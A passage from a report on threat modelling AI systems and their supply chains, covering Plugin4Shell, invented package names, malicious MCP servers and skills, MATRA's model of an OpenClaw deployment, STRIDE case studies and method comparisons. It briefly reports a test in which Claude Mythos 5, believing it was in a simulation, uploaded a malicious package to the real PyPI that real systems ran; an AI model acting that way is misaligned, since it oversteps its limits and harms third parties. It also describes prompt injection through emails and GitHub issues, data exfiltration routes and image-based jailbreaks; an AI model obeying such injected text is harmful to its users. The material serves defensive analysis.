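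The listing was the real one, so checking the publisher's name would not have helped. A signature from a key that only Anthropic held would have helped if the editor had checked it. Checking the name does help against lookalikes. In The Hacker News' *Open VSX Removes 77 Malicious Evil Twin Extensions Exfiltrating Developer Data* (2026), Manifold Security describes 77 extensions that copied the names and descriptions of real ones but came from unrelated accounts. Of these, 58 sent little more than the machine's name, and 19 sent a detailed description of the machine and the open project.

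How exposed a team was to either LiteLLM or the Cursor extension depended largely on how often it updated. If the retailer's pipeline fetches the newest version of everything once a day, at a time unrelated to the attack, its chances of picking up each one were:

LiteLLM: 3 hours / 24 hours = 12.5%

Cursor extension: 11 hours / 24 hours = 46%

A pipeline that ran every hour would have installed both versions, but a team that waited a full day before installing any new version would have avoided them. The Thoughtworks article recommends a short wait like this, with a faster route for urgent security fixes so that the delay doesn't leave known holes open. Waiting does little against a patient attacker. Help Net Security describes how the publisher of postmark-mcp, a tool server for agents, released fifteen clean versions before adding one line that leaked data.

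### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents can install plugins from marketplaces. To stop an author from changing a plugin after review, the marketplace records a 40-character hash of the reviewed snapshot, and the agent is supposed to install exactly that snapshot. Developers call this pinning. On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR published a way to bypass it. AIR reports in *Plugin4Shell* that the flaw affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

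Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains the trick. It relies on git, the program that stores the code's history, and on branches, which are named lines of development:

1. The marketplace reviews a plugin and pins its hash.
2. Whoever controls the plugin's repository creates a branch whose name is that same string of 40 characters, puts different code on it and makes it the default.
3. The agent asks git for the pinned hash. Git finds a snapshot and a branch that both match, and chooses the branch.
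4. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it has installed the pinned version.

Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same result. In every case the agent asked for the right code and did not look at what it had received. The repair takes one line:

run the plugin only if hash(installed snapshot) = pinned hash

The retailer's inference service performs this step when it recalculates a model's hash before loading it. Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by the time AIR published. Microsoft had not, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI and did not fix it.

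AIR calls the flaw "zero-click", which is fair for agents that update plugins automatically, as Claude Code and Codex do by default. However, the victim must already have installed the plugin, and the attacker must control its repository. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) adds that, for the first three agents, the repository's host must allow branch names that look like hashes. Bitbucket allows them, but GitHub does not. The "millions of agents" in AIR's headline therefore refers to agents that contained the flaw, and far fewer will have had a plugin that an attacker could use to exploit it.

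AIR had working exploits for all four agents. In separate research, it found 925 skills (packages of instructions and scripts for agents) hijacked from their maintainers, and says 134,000 agents used them. AIR concludes that the whole chain is proven. There is good evidence for both the exploits and the hijackings, but AIR doesn't report anyone combining them against real users. It also sells a marketplace and a filter, which it says the flaw did not affect.

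Its claim to have found the first supply chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem is hard to accept, because *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) had already reported in February that a project's settings files could make Claude Code run commands when a developer opened the project. Anyone who could add a file to a shared project could have attacked its developers that way.

### Package names that models invent

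Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker registers one of these names and uses it to deliver malicious code to anyone who installs the package.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models invent package names when generating code. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, extracted the names of the packages the code needed, and checked them against lists of real packages. The commercial models invented 5.2% of the names on average and the open models 21.7%. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names.

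The result on repetition matters more, because an attacker can't register 200,000 names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker can therefore ask a model common programming questions, note which false names recur, and register only those. If 1,000 developers ask such a question and the model gives the same false name half the time, about 500 of them will be given the name the attacker registered.

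Installing only packages from a list the team has already approved is safer than following the usual advice to check that a package exists. An attacker can register a missing name so that it passes the existence check, but the newly registered name won't be on the approved list.

The models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Agents in 2026 can often search a registry before they write code, so their rates could be much lower, and a team that needs a figure should measure its own agent. The experiment also doesn't measure how often attackers exploit the opportunity, only how often it arises.

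This problem can arise without a language model. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* describes research by the security company Koi, which found that Cursor, Windsurf and two other editors recommended extensions that were missing from Open VSX. The editors had inherited Microsoft's list of recommendations, and anyone could have claimed the missing names.

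*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos 5, working in what was meant to be a simulation, found setup instructions that named a package nobody had published. The model wrote a malicious package under that name and uploaded it to the real PyPI. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had run it. At least one of them was a security company's scanner.

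### Flaws in agent tools, and what a count of them means

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets them discover and call the tools a server offers. ETN, a Finnish electronics magazine, reports that Check Point, which sells security products, found security problems in 40% of 10,000 MCP servers. Such a percentage can count a server that anyone on the internet can command the same as one that merely keeps poor logs.

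Check Point's other count is easier to interpret. Among some 46,500 published packages, 428 contained a Claude Code settings file that a developer had included by accident. About one file in 13 still held a working token or key:

428 / 13 = about 33 packages, or 0.07%

That is a small share, but each of those tokens is ready to use. One stolen token was enough to publish the false Cline release.

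Figures for skills show how far a count of flaws can be from a count of attacks. According to Trent, the security company Snyk found at least one critical problem in 13.4% of the skills it examined, and some flaw in more than a third. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but if the retailer installed 20 skills at random these rates would give:

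at least one with a critical problem: 1 − 0.866^20 = 94%

at least one that is malicious: 1 − 0.9984^20 = 3%

People don't choose skills at random. More people have looked at a popular skill, while a malicious one often imitates a known brand so that users will install it. The 0.16% figure could also change quickly, because one attacker was responsible for more than half of the 157 malicious skills. If that attacker had been inactive that month, the count would have fallen by more than half without any improvement in security.

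Researchers have demonstrated an attack on AI steps in public build workflows, but there is no comparable count of affected projects. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes tests of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their developers' own GitHub repositories. In Anthropic's case, an instruction in a GitHub issue led the agent to run the attackers' code and expose credentials. The three companies had shipped similar default settings, so projects that copied them could have the same weakness. Counting those projects would require reading each one's settings, which may not reveal everything, as Cline's cache shows.

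OWASP's 2026 tally covers published security advisories, which are notices that a project has a flaw and usually a fix. Help Net Security lists the five projects with the most:

| Project | What it is | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 22 |
| AutoGPT | Agent framework | 15 |
| Dify | Platform for building AI applications | 13 |
| Roo-Code | Coding agent | 11 |

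Having the fewest advisories is not a good reason to choose a project. Advisories accumulate when researchers examine a project and its developers publish the findings, so a neglected project can have none. Counts also depend on developers' habits. Anthropic issued several patches for the flaw shown at Black Hat before giving it a public identifier, so a count of identifiers made in the meantime would have missed it. OWASP's non-profit status removes one reason to doubt its tally, but the tally is still subject to these gaps in reporting.

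These counts can't be turned into a rate of attack, because none of them includes both the number of attacks in a given period and the number of exposed targets. They are more useful to the retailer as a list of things to look for in its own systems, where it can find out whether a token has leaked or an agent skips a check.

### Old threats with new targets

Here, a threat counts as old if an engineer who had never heard of language models could have found it using the right diagram.

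| Case | Threat | Old or new? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file that runs a command | Elevation of privilege through a file from a stranger | Old |
| Backdoor in a model's weights | Tampering that leaves no visible code | New |
| LiteLLM | Theft of a publishing token through a build tool | Old |
| Extension that prompts the victim's coding agents | Malware partly written as instructions to a model | New |
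| Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace | Tampering with a trusted update | Old |
| The 77 lookalike extensions | Spoofing a publisher | Old |
| Plugin4Shell | Failure to check what arrived | Old |
| Malicious project settings file | Code that runs when a developer opens a folder | Old |
| postmark-mcp | A supplier that turns bad after earning trust | Old |
| Invented package names | Registering a name that others will ask for | Old method, new source of names |
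| Issue text that takes over a build agent | Prompt injection | New |

Most of the cases follow an old pattern. The Thoughtworks article compares the Cursor incident to SolarWinds, where a single trusted update gave attackers access to thousands of customers in 2020. For threat modelling, the article suggests asking what an attacker who controlled each developer tool could change or reach. That approach would have worked in 2020 too, and the same question applies to Cline's issue-sorting job.

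Coding agents make the answers worse, because they run commands and use the network with the developer's permissions. At the retailer, if a laptop holds the PyPI token, a compromised spelling extension on it is as dangerous as a compromised coding agent, so moving the token elsewhere addresses both risks.

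## Case studies: threat models of particular systems

How much a flaw would harm a team depends on what the team's system holds and can do, so a count of flaws doesn't show which one would be worst. Researchers have published threat models of several systems that contain AI, usually to demonstrate a method they designed.

### MATRA and a booking platform

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) models OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the false Cline release installed. MATRA's method starts from the harm a business fears and works back to the attacks that could cause it, whereas MAESTRO starts from the layers of the system.

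This deployment of the OpenClaw agent is hypothetical, but it uses the agent's documented features and default settings. A solo developer runs an online booking platform and uses the agent as an assistant. The agent takes instructions over the messaging app Telegram, answers customers' emails and runs commands on the developer's computer. It can also query the live database that the website, payments and sales reports depend on. By default, its commands run without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach.

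The method has four stages:

1. Draw a data-flow diagram and list the assets. There were seven: credentials, messaging accounts, workspace files, the agent's memory, the agent itself, the database and the platform's users. Users count because an attacker could send them fraudulent messages through the agent.
2. Rate how badly the business would suffer if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. This gave nine harmful scenarios, eight of them High.
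3. Build an attack tree for each scenario.
4. Rate the likelihood of each attack and combine it with the impact.

Only the poisoned memory scenario was rated below High, at Moderate. That rating looks low, since a false note in memory could lead the agent to cause several of the other eight scenarios.

Van hamme and colleagues considered four sources of threat: a malicious customer (low capability), a competitor (moderate), an opportunistic outsider (low to moderate) and accidents. Every tree has two objectives under an AND node. To steal customer records, for instance, an attacker has to make the agent follow instructions and get the data out. Each objective branches into the ways to achieve it, joined by OR. The analysts choose these from catalogues such as OWASP's and MITRE's, then check them against the diagram. Baek and colleagues note that these catalogues mostly sort threats along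 a single dimension, such as the component under attack, so the tree adds the connections between threats.

Each way of attacking gets a likelihood in two steps. The first compares the attacker's capability with the skill required. An attacker who has enough skill gets a High fit, one who falls a level short gets Moderate, and one who falls two levels short gets Low. The second step combines the fit with the chance of success against the existing defences:

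| Capability fit | Low chance of success | Moderate chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

An objective takes the highest likelihood among its attacks, because the attacker will choose the easiest one. A scenario takes the lowest likelihood among its objectives, because the attacker has to achieve all of them. Risk is likelihood multiplied by impact, with Low scored as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3.

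| Scenario | Source | Controls | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records stolen | Malicious customer | None | High | 9 |
| Customer records stolen | Malicious customer | Sandbox with no network access | High | 9 |
| Customer records stolen | Malicious customer | The sandbox, an email allow-list and cleaned output | Low | 3 |
| Platform disrupted by heavy queries | Competitor | None | High | 9 |
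| Platform disrupted by heavy queries | Competitor | Limits on queries | Low | 3 |
| Booking records corrupted | Accident | None | Moderate | 6 |
| Booking records corrupted | Accident | Read-only database account | Low | 3 |

The sandbox doesn't reduce the first risk because it confines only the agent's commands, and the tool that sends emails and Telegram messages runs outside it. An attacker can have the agent email the records, or put them in the URL of an image that Telegram fetches automatically. Closing these routes requires a list of approved email recipients and a filter that removes suspicious URLs from the agent's messages. The chance that the agent follows instructions in a malicious email stays High even with all these controls, because its job is to read customers' emails.

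Bookings can be corrupted without an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent leaves the "unpaid" condition out of the database command. The command also cancels paid bookings, and the payment system starts issuing refunds. Giving the agent a read-only account prevents this, but it also prevents the cancellations the developer wanted. The developer could instead have the agent hold each change until a person confirms it.

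All the ratings are expert judgement. Nobody attacked the deployment or measured how often the agent fails, and small changes in judgement can change the results. The final risk of 3 for stolen records holds only if getting the data out takes at least moderate skill. If it takes only low skill, the customer's fit is High, the table gives Moderate instead of Low, and the risk is 6. Van hamme and colleagues themselves describe this attack as needing little beyond a convincing message.

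The risk score of 6 for accidentally corrupted bookings has a different weakness. The impact table rates accidental corruption as Moderate and deliberate corruption as High, but each scenario uses the highest rating for any source, so the accident is rated High. With a Moderate rating, the risk would be 4 before the control and 2 after it.

The finding about the sandbox is more reliable than the scores because it follows from where each tool runs, which anyone can check, and doesn't depend on the numbers the analysts chose.

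### A tree worked by hand

A team with measurements can use probabilities instead of ratings. If the steps are independent, meaning that the success of one says nothing about the others, the rules are:

P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The second rule works because an OR node fails only if every branch fails. Here is the tree for stolen records, with invented probabilities:

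| Objective | Branch | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the attacker | Hidden text in the email | 0.2 |
| The agent follows the attacker | Hidden text in an attachment | 0.1 |
| The data get out | Email | 0.5 |
| The data get out | Image address in Telegram | 0.4 |
| The data get out | Command that sends a web request | 0.3 |

agent follows the attacker: 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28

data get out: 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.79

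records stolen: 0.28 × 0.79 = 0.22

The sandbox blocks the web request, which reduces the second figure to 0.70 but the result only to 0.20. If the allow-list and the filter then cut the other two routes to 0.05 each, the second figure falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10 and the result to about 0.03. The arithmetic is therefore consistent with MATRA's ratings of which controls matter.

### When one text drives several steps

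Steps carried out by an agent are rarely independent, because the same injected text can cause all of them. An attack might need the agent to look up records, copy them into a message and send it. In a test of 100 malicious emails, the agent obeys 20 and takes all three steps each time, and it ignores the other 80. Measured separately, each step happens 20% of the time. Multiplying gives:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

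The true figure is 20%, or 25 times as high. At an OR node, the formula instead overestimates the chance of success. If the attacker hides the instruction in three places and the agent obeys either all three or none, the chance of success is still 20%, but the formula gives 1 − 0.8³ = 49%.

The remedy is to split the calculation on the shared step:

P(attack) = P(obeys) × P(attack if it obeys) + P(ignores) × P(attack if it ignores)

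If the agent obeys the attacker 20% of the time and then completes each of the three steps with probability 0.9, the attack succeeds 0.2 × 0.9³ ≈ 15% of the time, because it cannot succeed when the agent doesn't obey. In the tree for stolen records, the team should measure the three exit routes only in attempts where the agent has followed the attacker, so that it can correctly multiply the probabilities of the two objectives.

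The same problem affects costs. If a malicious email costs £2 to write and serves two branches of an AND node, adding up the branches gives £4, although the attacker pays only once. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) explains that calculating from the leaves upwards does not work for trees with shared branches. Its method uses a binary decision diagram, which in effect repeats the split above for every step. The diagram can become exponentially large, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree. A team with one shared email and a dozen branches can still do the split by hand.

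MATRA takes the lowest likelihood at an AND node and the highest at an OR node, instead of multiplying probabilities. The AND rule is exactly right when one cause drives every step, but it overestimates the likelihood when the steps are independent. The OR rule underestimates the likelihood when the routes are independent. Three such routes with a 20% chance each give the attacker a 49% chance, but the rule gives 20%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths combine, and they advise teams to look at the full set of paths as well as the easiest one.

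### STRIDE on a pedestrian detector

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, applied STRIDE to a system that finds pedestrians in camera images for self-driving cars. They describe the participants by role:

| Role | Part in the analysis |
|---|---|
| Security engineer for machine learning | Led the sessions and judged how likely each threat was |
| Solution architect | Mapped the data-flow diagram and judged the impact on the system |
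| Data scientist | Identified weaknesses specific to machine learning |
| Machine learning operations engineer | Estimated the operational consequences |

The paper doesn't give the number of participants or identify who raised each threat, so readers can't tell what the session would have missed without the data scientist. Judging by subject, the data scientist probably raised the threats of poisoned images, backdoored models and model extraction, while any security engineer would know about missing logs, floods of traffic and stolen privileges. The paper does record that the data scientist showed that an attack called FGSM fooled the model, and that the team then made it a priority to train the model on altered images.

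The resulting matrix has 16 elements and all six STRIDE letters for each, which makes 96 cells. Each cell has a likelihood and a colour for the severity of the impact. Six of the likelihoods are High, 42 Medium and 48 Low. STRIDE per element would have given only 58 cells:

2 × 2 + 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 58

Because every cell of the matrix was filled in, the main danger, someone feeding the system false images, looks like several. It accounts for four of the six High ratings, which are for spoofing and tampering at the source of the camera images and on the flow that carries them. The other two are for denial of service, on that same flow and on the last process. Zhang and colleagues also write that the last process faces a high risk from images altered to hide pedestrians, which the matrix doesn't reflect.

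Most of the ten chosen controls are ordinary, such as encryption, access control, signatures, backup components and logs. The experiments tested the less ordinary part, a combination of four known techniques for making a model harder to fool. The figures below are miss rates for reasonably large and visible pedestrians, averaged over several detector settings.

| Attack | Without defences | With defences |
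|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned labels (10%) | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| FGSM and DeepFool together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences helped against every attack, but they also led to a few more missed pedestrians under ordinary conditions and increased processing time from 39 to 47 milliseconds per image. These results support the four techniques, but they don't show that the STRIDE session found the right threats, because a team could have picked the same techniques without it. The experiments also left out denial of service, which accounts for two of the six High ratings.

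### STRIDE on a healthcare system

In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025), Jaal and Bahsi applied STRIDE to a healthcare system whose sensors send patients' blood sugar, heart rate and oxygen levels to a hospital. A model uses the readings to support doctors' decisions. The system's data flow diagram has 2 external entities, 10 processes, 2 data stores and 25 data flows. They then analysed only the part that builds and runs the model: 4 processes, 1 data store and 9 data flows.

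Jaal and Bahsi's most useful advice is to draw the model registry, where the hospital keeps its models and their versions, as a data store. Some earlier researchers had drawn the model as an external entity. STRIDE considers only spoofing and repudiation for external entities, so an analyst following it would not consider tampering with the model or stealing it. Jaal and Bahsi also put trust boundaries between data preparation, model development and operation, because different teams may handle each.

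The registry receives patients' data and returns predictions, as a process would, but the diagram shows it as a data store. STRIDE does not apply spoofing or elevation of privilege to data stores, so nothing in the diagram prompts analysts to ask whether a malicious model file could run code when the system loads it. One of the experts who reviewed the study suggested splitting the registry in two, with one part for the model in use and one for older versions. The retailer's diagram instead separates the model store from the inference service.

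The analysis produced 18 threats, which the study sorts by type and not by who thought of them. Eight exploit how models learn or predict, and ten are conventional. The flow of patients' data to the model has some of each:

- Tampering: an attacker alters the readings slightly so that the model makes a wrong prediction.
- Information disclosure: an attacker reads the patient's data on the way.
- Denial of service: an attacker sends so many queries that doctors can't get an answer.

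Only the first needs knowledge of machine learning, but the second can help an attacker prepare for it by providing material for a substitute model. If a security team and a data science team review the system separately, each could miss that connection.

Jaal and Bahsi had no list of true threats to check their results against, so they surveyed four experts from their own professional networks, all with backgrounds in both fields. The experts agreed that the diagram made sense and that the threats were relevant, but said some were missing, including insiders, human error, physical attacks and backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi replied that these are not specific to machine learning, which is an odd reason, since ten of the study's 18 threats are conventional. The analysis misses insiders partly because of the diagram's boundaries. It treats the flow of the trained model from training to tuning as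 safe because both processes lie inside the same boundary, but a dishonest member of the development team would also work inside that boundary.

### Categories for altered images

STRIDE has long been difficult to apply to altered inputs. In 2020, Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* described one practitioner's threat model of Husky AI, a small system that recognises pictures of huskies. Microsoft's threat modelling tool generated 96 candidate threats, and the practitioner chose nine related to machine learning to try out. Six of the nine targeted files, code or software libraries, for example by replacing the stored model or altering the training pictures.

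The other three attacks used altered or random pictures to make the model give a wrong answer. The practitioner found these hard to classify, calling them spoofing in the main text but tampering in the appendix. Misclassifying a threat does little harm as long as somebody has written it down, and here the response under either category was to limit the number of queries.

### Attackers who don't compute gradients

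Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draw on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. The team describes each attack in five parts, which also work for a threat model:

| Part | Hypothetical email assistant | Real video service |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises emails | An AI application that processes videos |
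| Actor | A scammer | A hostile user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Hide an instruction in an email | Scan the service, then upload a crafted file |
| Weakness | The model confuses an email with an instruction | An outdated video program |
| Impact | The user receives a malicious link | The attacker reaches internal resources |

The actor can also be an ordinary user who causes harm by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the impact and working back to the attack, as Van hamme and colleagues do.

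One of their lessons is that attackers don't have to compute gradients. A gradient shows how much a model's error would change if each part of the input changed slightly. FGSM, the attack on the pedestrian detector, uses it like this:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

The attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error. Calculating those directions requires the model's weights, which most commercial systems don't reveal. Microsoft's testers found that simpler methods often worked as well or better. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when they asked in text, but often complied when they wrote the request on a picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study of 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded a phishing detector. The pages' makers had used tricks such as cropping or stretching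 a company's logo.

The report gives no success rates for the two approaches, so "often" is hard to interpret. A red team that prefers low-effort attacks will also mostly report low-effort successes. For the pedestrian detector, an attacker who extracts the model from a car can take as long as needed to compute gradients, so the FGSM results remain useful as a stress test, but they don't show what attackers are most likely to do. A threat model based only on those experiments would omit cruder attacks, such as putting tape over the camera.

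The flaw in the video service had nothing to do with the model. The service used an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for converting videos, and the attack worked like this:

1. The attacker uploads a playlist, a small text file that lists the addresses where pieces of a video are stored.
2. Some of the addresses point to machines inside the company's network, which the attacker can't reach.
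3. The service fetches them, because FFmpeg treats them as parts of the video.
4. The service's reply reveals details of the internal machines.

Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an environment with no network access. An engineer who knew nothing about AI could have found the threat by asking what an untrusted file could make the video process do. The Husky AI threat model included a similar threat, a malicious image that exploits a flaw in the image-processing code, but listed no defence against it. Bullwinkel and colleagues, like Cline's maintainers, don't say whether a threat model existed.

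### Where a classical review is enough

None of these cases includes a comparison group, such as a second team modelling the booking platform, the pedestrian detector or the hospital with plain STRIDE. It is therefore unclear how much of the result came from the new method and how much from careful people spending time on a diagram. A case study of three methods at a small company comes closer to a comparison. Microsoft's report covers far more systems, but all are Microsoft's own products, and the report doesn't give the number of ordinary flaws.

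The cases still suggest a way to divide the work. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to assume that a language model with untrusted input "will produce arbitrary output". An engineer who accepts this can ask what an attacker could do through the model. Asking that question would have protected Cline's release, and it leads to the booking platform's email allow-list, query limits and read-only account. The video service's engineer doesn't need to consider the model.

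This approach doesn't work for the pedestrian detector. A car has to act on the detector's output, and no warehouse record or database permission can show whether someone is crossing the road. If the team assumed that the output was arbitrary, it couldn't use the detector. The team needs to know how often the detector fails and under which attacks, which takes a data scientist and experiments. The hospital's model falls in between, because a doctor can check a prediction against the patient if the doctor has time and hasn't come to rely on the model.

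## Tests that compare threat modelling methods

To compare methods, researchers score each one's results against a list of known threats. Three measures are common:

precision = correct threats listed / all threats listed

recall = correct threats listed / all threats on the known list

productivity = correct threats listed / hours spent

Recall is the same as coverage. Suppose the retailer's website has 20 real threats, and a team spends four hours writing down 15 threats, 10 of them correct. Its precision is 67% (10 of 15), its recall is 50% (10 of 20) and its productivity is 2.5 correct threats an hour. A team can raise its recall by writing down everything it can think of, so a high recall means little unless you also know the precision.

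### STRIDE on ordinary software

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen studied 57 master's students who applied STRIDE by hand over three years of a university course. In the first two years, ten teams analysed an online newspaper system from about 50 pages of documentation. In the third year, different students analysed a similar system that already had login and access controls, to check that the results weren't specific to an unprotected design. Scandariato and colleagues concluded that STRIDE is not difficult to learn or carry out, but takes a fair amount of time and leaves many threats undetected.

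The newspaper system contained no AI. Beginners using STRIDE miss many threats in ordinary systems too, so if people using it on an AI system miss a threat, the AI may not be the reason.

STRIDE also has a second version, STRIDE per interaction. The analyst considers a source, a flow and a destination together, such as the customer sending a request to the web application, instead of taking each element alone. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated an earlier experiment that compared the two versions. Their 45 students worked on a home monitoring system in 22 teams, nearly all of them pairs. The original experiment had 110 students in larger teams.

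| Average per team | Original, per element | Original, per interaction | Replication, per element | Replication, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| Correct threats an hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

STRIDE per element did better in the original experiment and STRIDE per interaction did better in the replication, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The original experiment did find a significant difference in recall, which the replication didn't measure.

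One pair accounts for most of the gap between 2.5 and 3.57. It listed 40 threats in 55 minutes, 10 of them correct, for a score of 10.81 an hour. Without that pair, the per-interaction average falls from 3.57 to 2.77.

The replication was also too small to settle the question. If the true difference were 1.07 threats an hour, and teams varied as much as they did here, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting it would need:

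teams per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference² = 15.7 × 5.7 / 1.07² ≈ 78

The replication had 12 teams using one version and 10 using the other. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two versions were close enough to count as equivalent, and concluded that they are not. That conclusion is too strong, because the test only failed to show equivalence. A team can reasonably choose whichever version it finds easier to use. The per-interaction students said they quite liked their version, while most of the per-element teams said they did not like theirs.

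The precision figures partly measure how carefully students filled in a form. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if it lacked a description or a stated assumption, even when the students had identified the right threat category and element. One per-element team submitted 70 threats, and 63 counted as wrong.

The order of work may matter more than the version of STRIDE. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study, compared a technique that considers risk first with one that considers it last. The two were about equally productive, but the risk-first participants found twice as many high-priority threats. The risk-last participants found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. This gives some support to methods such as MATRA that start from the harm a business fears. It also shows that counting correct threats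 without regard to priority can miss the difference a business cares about most.

### Do diagrams and chatbots help people check threats?

Once a team has a list of possible threats, it has to decide which are realistic. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, tested whether data-flow diagrams and ChatGPT help with this in a pilot study of 41 students. Each student read descriptions of two development tasks, updating a code repository on GitHub and starting a program on Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. For each task, the student had to pick out the realistic threats from a list of five realistic and five false ones. Besides the descriptions, students had a data-flow diagram, access to ChatGPT (version 3.5), both or neither.

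| Help given | Real threats accepted, of 10 | False threats accepted, of 10 | Right answers, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The last column shows the number of real threats accepted plus the number of false ones rejected. Random guessing would average 10, so the students with the most help did hardly better than chance.

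ChatGPT seems to have made students more willing to accept threats, whether real or false. That could be worthwhile if missing a threat is far worse than investigating a false one. But all the students who used it took its first answer, and only 2 of the 21 had hands-on security experience. The model is also several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The tendency to accept the first answer is most worth testing again.

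Mbaka and Tuma report that the diagram made no clear difference, but in their own test, students without a diagram accepted more of the real threats (p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). With about ten students in each group, I wouldn't conclude that diagrams do harm.

The students also received a finished diagram, so the pilot did not test what a team learns by drawing one. A later study by Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, looked at the same question. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues summarise it as finding that written descriptions of the system and the threats are sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging whether an analysis is complete.

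The list of right answers is also debatable. One of the false threats was an outsider without a login submitting code to the repository. Mbaka and Tuma call it false because GitHub lets owners protect a branch against such changes, but owners have to set up that protection. A student who assumed the owner hadn't done so would lose a point for a reasonable worry.

### A bank with 63 known flaws

Security trainers publish applications with deliberate flaws for people to practise on. Each comes with a list of its flaws, so researchers don't have to rely on an expert's opinion of what could go wrong. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these applications. AzureGoat, a web application on Microsoft's cloud, has 7 listed flaws. VulnBank, a banking application, has 63, including 10 in its AI customer support,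 the part most like the retailer's support model.

They compared two tools. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool takes a data-flow diagram and derives threats from a fixed library based on STRIDE. ThreMoLIA uses a language model, here GPT-5. Jedrzejewski and colleagues describe how it is meant to work:

1. It collects design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models in a database.
2. When someone requests a threat model, it retrieves the documents most relevant to the request.
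3. It combines these with the request and a standing set of instructions, and sends the result to the language model.
4. It checks the threat model that comes back and gives it a quality score.

Its sources include STRIDE, MITRE ATLAS and several of OWASP's lists, so it has access to the AI threats. Neither tool received the list of flaws. An expert then marked a flaw as covered if at least one threat described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

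| Tool and input for VulnBank | Flaws covered, of 63 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 | 55.6% |
| ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 | 73.0% |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation | 54 | 85.7% |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | 52 | 82.5% |
| ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | 58 | 92.1% |

Microsoft's tool covered all the flaws in session management (how a site keeps track of who is logged in) and all those that affect the user's browser. It covered none of the 10 AI flaws, while the best ThreMoLIA results covered all 10.

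Taking the AI flaws out leaves 53 ordinary ones:

Microsoft's tool: 35/53 = 66%

ThreMoLIA, merged: 48/53 = 91%

So knowledge of AI threats doesn't explain the whole gap. ThreMoLIA's merged result still covered 13 more of the ordinary flaws.

That comparison isn't quite fair, though, because ThreMoLIA had two attempts and extra documentation that Microsoft's tool didn't get. With only the diagram, it covered 46 flaws. At most 10 of those were AI flaws, so it covered at least 36 ordinary ones, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool. When the tools had similar input, then, knowledge of AI could explain nearly all of the gap. Much of the lead ThreMoLIA gained beyond that could come from the extra documentation.

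The two results listed 54 and 52 flaws. They had 48 in common, so merging them gave 58. More documentation lowered the total slightly. A team using a tool like this should probably run it more than once and combine the lists.

### Which ordinary flaws the classical tool missed

The results for AzureGoat are more revealing, although there are only seven flaws. ThreMoLIA covered all of them from the diagram and description. Microsoft's tool covered four:

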